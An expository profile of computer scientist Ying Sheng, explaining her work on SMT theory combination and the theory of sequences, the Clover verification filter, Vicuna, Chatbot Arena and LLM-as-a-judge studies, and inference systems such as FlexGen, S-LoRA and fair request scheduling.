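# Ying Sheng: from formal verification at Stanford to LMSYS and language model systems

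## Who is Ying Sheng, and what did she contribute to formal verification?

Ying Sheng (盛颖) is a computer scientist who runs the company RadixArk. She co-founded LMSYS, a non-profit that released the chatbot Vicuna and the comparison site Chatbot Arena. She also started SGLang with others, an open-source program that runs language models for many users at once.

Her doctorate was in an older branch of computer science, automated reasoning, and her main papers from 2020 to 2022 belong to it.

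| Date | Position or degree |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Research intern, Microsoft Research Asia, with Chin-Yew Lin |
| 2016 | Bachelor's degree, ACM Honored Class, Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| 2017 | Master's degree in computer science, Columbia University |
| 2018 | Quantitative software engineer, Two Sigma |
| From 2018 | Doctoral student at Stanford University under Clark Barrett |
| 2021 | Research intern, Facebook Novi, with David Dill |
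| 2022 | PhD resident at X, Google's "moonshot" laboratory, working on AI for code |
| 2023–2024 | Visiting researcher, University of California, Berkeley, with Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez |
| October 2024 – August 2025 | Member of technical staff at xAI, co-leading the inference team |
| Now | Runs RadixArk |

### Training

Sheng won a silver medal in 2011 in China's National Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. As an undergraduate in Shanghai, she coached a university team that finished ninth at the 2015 world final of the ICPC, the main programming contest for universities. She later competed at Columbia, winning the Greater New York regional in 2017 and reaching the world final in 2018.

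Her research at Columbia was in theoretical computer science. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) studies functions that take n yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. The task is to tell, from as few evaluations as possible, whether an unknown function depends on at most k of its inputs or is far from every function that does. The basic method takes a random input string and flips a random batch of the positions not yet known to matter. If the answer changes, a binary search within the batch finds a position that matters. The test rejects once it has found more than k such positions. A refined version needs a number of evaluations that grows roughly as k² and does not depend on n. An algorithm that cannot adjust its queries to earlier answers needs exponentially more, on the order of 2^(k/3).

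*Subspace Embedding and Linear Regression with Orlicz Norm* (Andoni, Lin and colleagues, 2018) is about fitting a line or plane to data when the penalty for errors grows more slowly than the square of the error. Its method compresses the problem into a smaller one that uses ordinary distances, but the answer is approximate. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, as is customary in theoretical computer science, so the order doesn't show how much she contributed.

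New doctoral students at Stanford rotate through several research groups, and Sheng matched with Barrett in her fourth rotation. She gives dates for her earlier degrees but no year or dissertation title for her doctorate.

### Formal verification and SMT solvers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program or circuit meets a specification, a precise statement of what it should do. It aims to cover all inputs, whereas testing runs a program on only some of them. In *Reasoning About Vectors using an SMT Theory of Sequences*, Sheng, Nötzli and colleagues (2022) give a small example, a function that swaps entries i and j of a list of integers. Part of its specification is that the list stays unchanged if both positions exist and hold equal values.

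A verification tool turns the code and the specification into one logical formula. The assignments in the code become equations between the list before and the list after. The tool then adds the condition on i and j and the opposite of the desired conclusion, namely that the list did change. A solver searches for values that make the whole formula true. If it finds any, they describe a concrete bug. If it proves that there are none, no input can violate the specification. The proof covers only what the specification states, and a function that did nothing would also satisfy this one.

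The solver is usually an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula about things such as numbers, lists or bit-vectors (fixed-length strings of bits) can be made true. Barbosa, Barrett and colleagues describe in *cvc5* how the solver that Sheng worked on divides this task. A propositional solver treats each atomic claim, such as x < y, as a yes-or-no variable and proposes truth values for these variables. Theory solvers, each specialised in one kind of data such as integers or bit-vectors, then check whether the claims can hold together. If they cannot, the theory solver returns a clause that rules out that combination, and the search resumes.

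### Combining theories

Programs and the formulas they produce often mix kinds of data. A list of integers, for example, needs both a theory of lists and a theory of integers. In 1979 Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published a general method for combining two theory solvers without changing their internals. The method splits the formula into two parts, one per theory, that share only variables. It then guesses an *arrangement*, which specifies whether each pair of shared variables is equal or different. Each solver checks its own part together with the arrangement. If both accept the same arrangement, the combined formula is satisfiable.

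That last step requires models of matching size as well as agreement about equalities. Each solver has found a model, a collection of elements in which its part of the formula is true, and the two models can be merged only if they have the same number of elements of each shared kind. Nelson and Oppen's method therefore requires both theories to be *stably infinite*, which means that any satisfiable formula must also be satisfiable in a model with infinitely many elements. Both models can then be enlarged to the same infinite size. Integers meet this condition, but fixed-width bit-vectors, which verification tools use for hardware and much low-level software, do not, because each width allows only a finite number of vectors (sixteen for 4 bits).

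In *Politeness for the Theory of Algebraic Datatypes* (2020), Sheng, Zohar and colleagues addressed this difficulty for lists, trees and records. Sheng was first author of the paper, her first in the field, and it won the best paper award at that year's International Joint Conference on Automated Reasoning (IJCAR).

In a constructed example, a formula requires x₁, x₂ and x₃ to be three different lists, each containing a single bit. Only two such lists exist, [0] and [1], so the formula is unsatisfiable. But the formula constrains only the lists ("x₁ is not empty, its tail is empty, x₁ differs from x₂") and has no variables for their elements, so the two solvers share no element variables to arrange. The list solver can use three distinct elements a, b and c to find the model [a], [b], [c], while the bit-vector solver receives no constraints. Both return "satisfiable", so the combined result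 is wrong.

### Politeness

Silvio Ranise, Christophe Ringeissen and Calogero Zarba introduced polite combination in 2005. It requires one theory, called the polite theory, to have two properties so that the other can be almost any theory.

The first is *smoothness*. If a formula has a model, it must also have models of every larger size. The second is *finite witnessability*, which requires a computable function, the witness, that rewrites a formula φ into wit(φ). The rewritten formula may contain new variables, but it must be equivalent to φ when those variables are existentially quantified. If wit(φ) is satisfiable, it must also have a model in which every element is the value of some variable, so an arrangement of the variables determines the model's size. The combination method shrinks the polite theory's model to the elements named by variables, then uses smoothness to enlarge it to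 the size of the other theory's model.

For lists, the witness defined by Sheng and her co-authors makes the construction of each list explicit. Where φ states that x is non-empty, the witness adds x = cons(e, z), where e is a fresh element variable and z is a fresh list variable. In the example, this produces three element variables, e₁, e₂ and e₃. The definition also adds other variables because the formula mentions tails, but they do not affect the outcome. The solvers must agree on which of e₁, e₂ and e₃ are equal, and there are only five possible arrangements. If all three differ, the bit-vector solver rejects the arrangement because a bit has only two possible values. In the other four, at least two are equal, say e₁ and e₂. Then x₁ and x₂ have the same first element and the same empty tail, so they are the same list, and the list solver rejects the arrangement. Since all five arrangements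 are rejected, the solvers correctly conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable.

The original proof of the polite method contained an error. Dejan Jovanović and Barrett found it in 2010 and repaired the method with a stricter condition, which later authors named *strong politeness*. It requires that the small, fully named model still exist after one adds any arrangement to wit(φ). The difference shows up in a theory whose only rule is that there are at least two elements. In this theory, a formula that mentions x and w without constraining them has a fully named model with two elements. But if one adds the arrangement x = w, a fully named model would have only one element, which violates the rule. A better witness fixes this by adding two new variables and the condition that they differ.

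Strong politeness is harder to prove directly because the proof has to deal with every possible arrangement. The 2020 paper gives a shortcut called *additivity*. A witness is additive if, after it has rewritten a formula, one can add equalities and disequalities between element variables and apply the witness again without changing the meaning or the set of element variables. Sheng and colleagues proved that every additive witness is a strong one, so it is enough to prove ordinary politeness and check additivity. The shortcut also works for the existing witnesses for the theories of equality, arrays, sets and multisets.

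Their main theorem is that the theory of algebraic datatypes, as defined by the common SMT-LIB standard, is strongly polite with respect to its elements. The delicate part of the proof is shrinking a model without making different lists equal. In one example, the lists [2, 3] and [2, 4] must remain different, but only the elements 1 and 2 have names. Shrinking the model removes 3 and 4, so the construction replaces the lists with ones of different lengths, for instance [1, 1, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1, 1].

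The argument from length does not work for types such as ordered pairs, which cannot grow. For these types, a second witness names every component, and the general theorem combines the two cases. A recent survey had left open whether even plain lists were strongly polite, so the paper filled a gap in a theory that solvers already used routinely.

### Polite but not strongly polite

Sheng, Zohar and colleagues (2021) proved in *Politeness and Stable Infiniteness* that some polite theories are not strongly polite, whatever witness is chosen. Until then, nobody knew whether the stricter condition excluded anything. Their example was a theory that Filipe Casal and João Rasga had earlier studied for another purpose. It has two kinds of element and no operations. Its models have either exactly two elements of the first kind and infinitely many of the second, or at least three of each.

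The theory is polite because the witness adds three fresh variables of each kind, and a finite model with three or more elements of each kind is always available. But an arrangement can put all the first-kind variables into two groups. A model in which a variable names every element then has two elements of the first kind and only finitely many of the second, because a formula has finitely many variables. The theory does not allow such a model, and the proof shows that every other witness has the same problem. The combination method also fails on this theory. When the theory is combined with one that permits exactly one element of each kind, the result has no models, but the method returns "satisfiable" for a trivially true formula.

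It was still unknown whether some other method could combine theories that are merely polite. In *Being polite is not enough (and other limits of theory combination)*, Toledo, Przybocki and Zohar (2025) showed that no method can do so in general, by giving two decidable theories, one of them polite, whose combination is undecidable.

The rest of the 2021 paper is about speed. Polite combination has to arrange all variables of the shared kinds, including those that only one side uses, and the number of possible arrangements grows very quickly as variables are added. Sheng and colleagues proved that for any kind of data on which the other theory is stably infinite, it is enough to arrange the variables that both sides use, as Nelson and Oppen did. For other kinds, such as bit-vectors, the method still arranges all the variables. In their example, a list of pairs of integers and 4-bit vectors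 has integer variables that only the list side uses. With nine of them, the new method reduces the number of possible arrangements from 231,950 to two.

The evaluation is thin, as the paper acknowledges. The benchmarks came from a verifier for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and can hold money. On all but one of the benchmarks that the solver CVC4 could handle, theory combination took 10% of the running time or less, which left little to gain. On the exception, the change cut the total time from 81.5 to 34.9 seconds and the combination time from 20.3 to 3.4 seconds. The paper correctly reports the reduction in combination time as 83%, but it reports the reduction in total time as 75%, when its own timings give about 57%. Most of the time saved was outside the combination step, probably because fewer shared terms meant less work for the other solvers. With only one such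 benchmark, the evaluation doesn't establish how often gains this large occur.

### Smart contracts and the theory of sequences

In 2021 Sheng interned at Novi, the digital-payments unit of Facebook (later Meta), where she worked on smart contract verification with David Dill. Novi's engineers used the Move Prover, a tool that checks contracts written in the Move language for the Diem blockchain. The prover translates each contract and its specification into formulas for an SMT solver.

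Move programs use vectors, which are lists that can grow and shrink. SMT solvers had no good standard way to represent them. The closest option was the theory of arrays, but its arrays have no adjustable length, so an encoding of vectors must model length separately and add rules such as "two vectors are equal if and only if they have the same length and the same contents". These rules quantify over all vectors and positions, which makes solvers slower and less reliable. Frustration with this encoding in the Move Prover partly motivated the paper on sequences, which appeared at IJCAR 2022 with Sheng as first author. Part of the work dates from her internship.

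The theory of sequences has built-in operations for length, reading, updating, extraction and concatenation, so the swap function from earlier needs no auxiliary rules. A short, quantifier-free formula with two nested updates describes its effect.

Sheng and colleagues gave two sets of reasoning rules. The basic set adapts methods for text strings and turns every read or update at position i into a statement that the vector is a concatenation of the part before i, one element, and the part after. Concatenations take a lot of computation to reason about, so the extended set adds rules from array solvers and can often handle reads and updates directly. They proved that any answer from either set is correct, but did not guarantee that the rules always reach an answer, since nobody knows whether even weaker theories of this sort are decidable.

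They implemented both in cvc5 and compared them with Z3, a widely used SMT solver that began at Microsoft, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

| Benchmarks solved | cvc5, basic rules | cvc5, extended rules | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diem smart contracts (558) | 542 | 547 | 443 |
| Translated array problems (551) | 242 | 390 | 170 |

The extended rules help most on the array problems, as expected, because these consist almost entirely of reads and updates. Z3 was at some disadvantage on them because it had no built-in update operation, so each update had to be expressed through extraction and concatenation. The Diem results are a better guide to practical use because they come from real contracts. There, the basic rules already provided nearly all the advantage over Z3, and the extended rules solved five more problems and were somewhat faster.

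### cvc5

cvc5, the solver behind these experiments, is the latest in a series of "cooperating validity checkers", open-source programs that Stanford and the University of Iowa have developed with other universities. It builds on CVC4, and its additions include a new bit-vector solver and a module that writes proofs for other programs to check, so users can verify a result without having to trust a very large program. The paper describing cvc5 won the best tool paper award at TACAS 2022, a conference on tools for the construction and analysis of systems, according to the project's list of papers, *Publications*.

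Barbosa and colleagues ran cvc5, CVC4 and Z3 on 379,750 problems from the standard SMT-LIB collection, giving each solver 20 minutes per problem. cvc5 solved 346,638, slightly more than CVC4 (342,559) and Z3 (340,819). But Z3 did better on several kinds of arithmetic, and cvc5 had become somewhat worse than CVC4 on integer problems while its developers added support for proofs. CVC4's industrial users were moving to cvc5 when the paper appeared. They included Amazon, which uses the solver to reason about access policies for its cloud services, and Certora, which verifies smart contracts.

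Sheng is one of 16 authors, again listed alphabetically, and the paper does not specify individual contributions. Her own research relates to two features of cvc5. The solver supports the theory of sequences, which is a non-standard theory. It also coordinates its theories by polite combination, a mechanism inherited from CVC4, and her first two papers in the field had helped establish how widely that mechanism applies.

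## How did she move to language models and help to found LMSYS?

Sheng turned to language models while she was a doctoral student in automated reasoning. In 2022 she was a PhD resident at X, where she worked with Michele Catasta on AI for code. The team moved to Google's Labs group during her stay. Her first projects on large language models, FlexGen and Vicuna, appeared in early 2023. FlexGen is a program for running big models with little GPU memory, and Vicuna is a chatbot. From 2023 to 2024 she was a visiting researcher at Berkeley with Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez, two professors who work on computer systems and machine learning.

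Her move from formal verification to language models was gradual. She was joint first author on two papers in 2023, one in June on evaluating chatbots and one in October on using a language model to help verify programs. Both list Stanford as her affiliation.

### Clover

The October paper is the clearest link between her two fields. A verifier can check code against a specification automatically, but writing the specification takes time and expertise. A language model can write both the code and the specification, but the specification may be so weak that faulty code satisfies it.

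*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) proposed a way to filter out such failures. Chuyue Sun and Sheng contributed equally to the paper, and their co-authors were Oded Padon of VMware Research and Barrett, Sheng's adviser. The method needs three versions of the same intention: the code, formal annotations stating what must hold before and after it runs, and a docstring, or plain-language description. For a function that finds the largest number in an array, the annotations require a non-empty array, a result at least as large as every element, and a result that is itself an element. Without the last condition, a function could return a number that isn't in the array and still pass verification.

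Clover checks every pair of components in both directions. In one check, Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, proves that the code meets the annotations. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one component from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original.

| Starting from | Clover obtains | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Code and annotations | No reconstruction | Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations |
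| Annotations | New code | Same outputs as the original on five inputs |
| Docstring | New code | Same outputs as the original on five inputs |
| Docstring | New annotations | Dafny proves that both sets are equivalent |
| Annotations | New docstring | GPT-4 judges whether both mean the same |
| Code | New docstring | GPT-4 judges whether both mean the same |

A program must pass all six tests. Passing either of the two that rely on Dafny is a proof. But five test inputs can miss a difference, and GPT-4 often overlooked information that appeared in only one of the two docstrings.

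Sun and colleagues wrote 60 short textbook programs in Dafny and made four faulty variants of each. They chose faults that Dafny alone would miss, such as a weakened annotation that the code still satisfied. With one attempt at each check, Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%). With ten attempts, only one of which had to pass, it accepted 52 (87%). It rejected all 240 faulty variants in both settings. Most rejections of correct programs happened because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax.

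The extra attempts also made it easier for faulty programs to pass individual checks. When the annotations and docstring were both weakened in the same way, the check that reconstructed annotations from the docstring caught 44 of 60 cases with one attempt but only 30 with ten. Other checks caught the rest. The perfect rejection rate therefore depended on combining the checks, and results from 60 small programs can't show how well the combination would work on large ones.

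A test on 50 Dafny programs that other researchers had translated from Python was more informative about practical use. Seventeen were outside Clover's scope, mostly because they used auxiliary functions. Clover accepted 24 of the remaining 33, and all 24 were correct. Six of the nine it rejected contained real errors, such as a docstring that contradicted the conditions on the input. Clover therefore accepted 24 of the 27 correct programs, or 89%.

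The filter can also choose among a model's attempts. Given only the docstring, GPT-4 produced correct code and annotations for 24 of the 60 textbook programs on its first try, and for 41 within twenty tries. Clover found at least one correct answer for 39 of those 41 and accepted no incorrect ones. A person still has to check that the docstring describes the right function, because the code, annotations and docstring can all agree and still describe the wrong one.

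Sheng also co-authored *DafnyBench* (2024), which builds on Clover's collection of programs. Its 782 programs test whether models can restore the hints a verifier needs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate on this task has since risen from about 68% to about 89%.

### Vicuna and the founding of LMSYS

LMSYS, short for Large Model Systems, grew out of Vicuna, a chat model that the group released in March 2023. The group built Vicuna from LLaMA, a language model from Meta that could continue a text but had not been trained as a chat assistant. They fine-tuned LLaMA, or trained it further on a smaller set of examples, using conversations that people had shared through ShareGPT, a browser plug-in for publishing ChatGPT sessions.

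Wei-Lin Chiang, one of the Berkeley members, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Building the Future* that Vicuna began as "just a fun project" and that its quality surprised the team. They quickly bought the domain lmsys.org so they could publish a blog post and run a demonstration.

The announcement had twelve authors. Chiang, Lianmin Zheng, Zhuohan Li, Zhanghao Wu and Siyuan Zhuang were at Berkeley, Zi Lin was at UC San Diego and Yonghao Zhuang was at Carnegie Mellon. Hao Zhang was moving from a postdoctoral position at Berkeley to a professorship at San Diego. Sheng was the only one from Stanford. The three senior authors were Stoica, Gonzalez and Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon and at MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi. The nine junior authors are listed alphabetically, followed by the senior ones, also alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how they divided the work.

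Zheng, a doctoral student of Stoica and Gonzalez, lists himself as a lead of both Vicuna and Chatbot Arena. Like Sheng, he came from the ACM Honored Class in Shanghai, according to his Linux Foundation speaker biography. Zhang co-founded and ran LMSYS, according to his UC San Diego page. In the announcement of a 2023 Imperial College London talk, *How to Train Your Vicuna*, he described serving more than 20 chatbots on a limited number of GPUs donated by universities. Chiang had earlier worked on SkyPilot, a framework for running AI jobs in the cloud, and later became one of the Arena's two leads.

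Sheng lists among her projects Vicuna and FastChat, the group's open-source platform for training, serving and evaluating chatbots. Her own contribution is clearer in the evaluation paper that followed, on which she, Zheng and Chiang were joint first authors.

LMSYS was at first a loose collaboration. *In the Arena*, an episode of the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, calls it a student club at Berkeley. By spring 2024 Zhang was describing it as a non-profit. Sheng, who also counts herself among the founders, says the non-profit corporation's purpose is to incubate early-stage open-source projects. This aim is broader than maintaining one chatbot, and LMSYS later hosted SGLang.

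### Chatbot Arena

The title of the Vicuna announcement gave the chatbot's quality as 90% of ChatGPT's, with an asterisk, based on GPT-4's judgments. It was still unclear whether a model's judgments could replace people's. Existing benchmarks were of little help because they mostly asked for short answers that a program could mark, and a chat assistant scored about the same on them as the base model it was built from.

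Chatbot Arena collected people's opinions directly. A visitor types any question, and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for the better model or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so that their reputations can't influence it. The site gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

Each vote compares only two models, and turning the votes into a ranking requires a statistical model. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) names the two usual choices, the Bradley–Terry model and the closely related Elo system from chess. Both give every model a rating R, such that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

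P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points raises that to about 64%. An Elo rating changes after each vote, and it changes more when the result is unexpected. Bradley–Terry instead uses all the votes at once to find the ratings that make them most probable, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

The formula also ranks models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B in 60% of their contests and B beats C in 60% of theirs, each pair's ratings differ by about 70 points, and A should beat C about 69% of the time. This works only to the extent that a single number can capture a model's quality. If A is best at mathematics and C at poetry, the result depends on what visitors ask.

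### Language models as judges

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong language model could replace human voters, a practice they named LLM-as-a-judge. To test this, they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, mathematics and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

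Six models answered all the questions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, as well as the pairs behind 3,000 votes sampled from the Arena. The team measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question.

On MT-Bench's first-turn questions, GPT-4 agreed with the human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. On the Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the public 87% of the time. The paper's widely repeated claim of "over 80% agreement" rests on these results, which exclude ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, more than a third of the comparisons. With everything included, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 66% of the time and the experts agreed with each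 other 63% of the time, while random guessing would give 33%. By both measures, GPT-4 agreed with the experts slightly more often than they agreed with each other, but reasonable judges often differed about a chatbot's answer.

Agreement also depended on how much the two models differed in quality. It was about 70% when they were close and nearly 100% when they were far apart. This kind of judge is therefore least reliable for comparing models of similar quality, which is where developers most need it.

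The paper is at least as useful for its tests of how judges fail. To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked a judge to compare the two answers in both orders. To measure bias toward longer answers, they took 23 answers that contained a list and inserted a reworded copy of that list into each, which added length but no information. The judge failed if it preferred the longer version.

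| Judge (2023) | Same verdict in both orders | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 91.3% |

The position test was deliberately hard, using two answers so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart. Still, the errors went mostly in one direction, with Claude-v1 favouring whichever answer came first in 75% of cases. The paper's remedy is to ask twice, with the order reversed, and count a win only if both verdicts match. Showing GPT-4 a few examples of good judgments raised its consistency to 77.5%, but the longer prompts cost four times as much.

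The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to say whether the bias existed. A proper experiment would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

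GPT-4 also misjudged answers to math problems that it could solve itself. In 20 trials with ten questions, it marked a wrong answer as correct 14 times, apparently because the answers it was given misled it. Telling it to solve the problem first cut this to six, although it often copied mistakes from the given answers into its own solution. When it solved the problem separately and was then given that solution as a reference, the number fell to three.

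Another experiment is relevant to which answers such a judge scores highly. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on different amounts of conversation and compared the resulting models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 graded their answers out of ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning text (tokens) | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
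| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | Not given | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on about 3,000 selected conversations more than doubled the MT-Bench score but barely changed the MMLU score. Zheng and colleagues thought this was because a small, good dataset quickly teaches a model the style that GPT-4 prefers, which is approximately the style people prefer. They therefore recommended using both kinds of benchmark. The results also qualify the 90% figure in Vicuna's announcement. Vicuna-13B came close to GPT-3.5 on humanities questions, winning 47.5% of its comparisons while GPT-3.5 won 53.8%, but in mathematics it won 18.0% while GPT-3.5 won 63.8%.

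The judges in these tests are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The method became common practice, and *FairJudge* (2026) is one of many later attempts to make such judges less biased and more consistent.

### The Arena since then

The Arena outgrew LMSYS and became a separate company under Chiang and Anastasios Angelopoulos. By the time Latent Space interviewed them, more than a million people had voted, and the two had introduced "style control", which corrects for voters' taste in presentation. Latent Space later put the company's value at $1.7 billion.

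The most prominent criticism came in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). According to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, its charges include private testing, selective disclosure of results and unequal access to the Arena's data. If a developer can test several versions in private and publish only the best score, part of that score is luck. The operators replied that the critique contained factual errors and misrepresented how often the site showed open and closed models. Latent Space reported that they also said they had been open about pre-release testing and that nobody can pay to join or leave the ranking. However, a developer who can choose the best of several scores still has an advantage, even if the operators are open about private testing.

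In 2026 the Arena was still a standard reference, though some people distrusted it. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists, too few to represent the field. All eight doubted leaderboard rankings in general but still used them to narrow down their options.

There is no sign that Sheng had any role in the Arena by then. The programme for SGLang's 2026 summit lists her as co-founder and chief executive of RadixArk, and Zheng as a member of technical staff at Meta. LMSYS continued without the Arena, and by December 2025 the latest posts on its blog were about SGLang and faster inference.

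## What did she build to run language models, and how does it work?

Between early 2023 and early 2024, Sheng co-wrote papers on four programs for inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. FlexGen runs very large models on one small GPU, and S-LoRA serves thousands of customised versions of a model at once. The Virtual Token Counter shares a server fairly among its users, and SGLang speeds up programs that call a model many times. Sheng was first author of the papers on FlexGen and the Virtual Token Counter, and joint first author of the S-LoRA paper with Shiyi Cao of Berkeley. Accounts differ on who made SGLang.

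### Memory and the KV cache

A language model first processes the whole prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. In the next stage, decoding, it generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to the text for the next step.

In every layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it compares the newest token with the keys of all earlier ones, and the results determine how much each value counts. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so a serving engine stores them in memory, called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them at every step.

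Each decoding step also reads all of the model's weights from memory but does little arithmetic with them for a single request. Engines therefore process many requests in a batch, so that they read the weights once per step for the whole batch. But each request needs its own KV cache, so memory limits the size of the batch.

*FlexGen* (Sheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters whose weights take up 325 GB. Each token adds one key and one value to the cache in each of the model's 96 layers. Each key or value consists of 12,288 two-byte numbers, so a token takes up 2 × 96 × 12,288 × 2 bytes, or about 4.7 MB. A request with 512 tokens of input and 32 of output needs about 2.6 GB of cache. A batch of 512 such requests needs 1.2 TB, nearly four times as much as the weights.

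### FlexGen

FlexGen runs a model that doesn't fit in the GPU's memory by also using the computer's main memory and disk. It suits jobs that don't need immediate results, such as extracting information from all of a company's documents.

Earlier systems of this kind took one small batch through all the layers to produce a token, then loaded all the weights again for the next token. FlexGen loads one layer and applies it to several batches in turn before moving to the next layer, so many more requests share each load. But it has to keep the caches of all those batches in main memory or on disk. Sheng and her co-authors proved that this schedule moves at most twice as much data as the best possible one.

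FlexGen must also choose what share of the weights, the KV cache and the intermediate results to put on the GPU, in main memory and on disk, which makes nine percentages. Computation and the transfers between devices all run at once, so FlexGen estimates the time for each layer as that of the slowest task. For a given batch size, it then uses linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) to find the percentages that minimise the estimated time without exceeding any device's memory. The estimate is imperfect, and manual tuning often found a better placement.

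Compression reduces the traffic further. FlexGen takes 64 numbers at a time, finds the smallest and largest, and rounds each number to one of 16 evenly spaced levels between them, so each takes four bits instead of sixteen. In a group that runs from −1 to 2, the levels are 0.2 apart, so 0.33 becomes 0.4. With both weights and cache compressed, OPT-175B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell only from 75.8% to 75.6%.

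The main test ran OPT-175B on a T4, a GPU with 16 GB of memory, in a machine with 208 GB of main memory.

| System | Requests processed together | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Accelerate | At most 2 | 0.01 |
| DeepSpeed ZeRO-Inference | At most 2 | 0.01 |
| FlexGen | 256 | 0.69 |
| FlexGen with 4-bit compression | 144 | 1.12 |

The tradeoff is a very long wait. The compressed version took about 4,000 seconds to finish its 144 answers, so each answer grew by roughly one token every two minutes. Without compression, a block took about 12,000 seconds, or more than three hours.

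The paper reports a 69-fold gain without compression and a 112-fold gain with it. The smaller figure is the fairer comparison, since the other two systems ran uncompressed. FlexGen's advantage depends on the model being too big for the GPU. On the 6.7-billion-parameter version of OPT, which fit on the GPU, FlexGen produced 25.26 tokens per second and Accelerate produced 25.12.

### S-LoRA

Companies often fine-tune one base model for many tasks or customers. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, reduces the computing resources this takes by leaving the base weights unchanged and training a small correction, called an adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix W, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix A and an 8 × 4,096 matrix B. Together, A and B contain 65,536 numbers, 1/256 as many as W.

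A server can add AB to W in advance, but it then has to store a full-size model for every adapter. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, keep the two apart by using the identity

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB

where x is the input to the layer. All requests use the same W, so the engine computes the expensive product xW for a whole batch at once, whichever adapters the requests need. Custom GPU code then computes the small term xAB for each request.

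S-LoRA keeps the adapters in main memory and copies only those it needs to the GPU, fetching some ahead of time for requests still in the queue. Since adapters vary in size and KV caches grow, GPU memory could soon fill with gaps too small to use. vLLM, another serving engine, had already dealt with this problem for the KV cache by dividing the cache into small pages that can go anywhere in memory. S-LoRA puts the adapters in the same pool of pages as the cache. Sheng also co-wrote the 2023 paper on vLLM with eight others.

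The following results are in requests per second for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on one A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory.

| Adapters | S-LoRA | vLLM | Hugging Face PEFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA slowed by about 5% when the number of adapters rose from five to 2,000. Its fourfold lead over vLLM is less informative, because vLLM didn't support LoRA at the time. The team had to run a separate merged model for each adapter. On a 13-billion-parameter model with two adapters, S-LoRA was only 17% faster than vLLM. With a single adapter, merging it into the base model is faster than computing the two parts separately.

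### Sharing a server fairly

Most engines handled requests in order of arrival, so one user who sent many at once could delay everyone else. Many providers respond by limiting requests per minute, but they then reject requests even when the server has spare capacity. A long document also counts the same as a short question under these limits.

In *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) count tokens instead. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter, keeps a running total for each user. It adds the input tokens when a request starts and the output tokens as the model produces them. In the experiments, each output token counts double because it takes longer to process. The next request comes from the waiting user with the lowest total. When someone returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises their total to at least the lowest among the users already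 waiting. Otherwise they could monopolise the server until their total caught up.

The guarantee applies to any two users, f and g, who both have requests waiting throughout a period from t₁ to t₂. If W is the weighted number of tokens each receives in that period, then

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

Here w_p and w_q are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest permitted input, and M is the number of tokens that fit in a running batch. The limit doesn't depend on the length of the period, so the gap can't keep growing. In the main experiments M was 10,000, which gives a limit of 40,000 weighted units, or 20,000 output tokens. The paper also proves that no scheduler that keeps the GPU as full as possible and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a gap smaller than half this limit.

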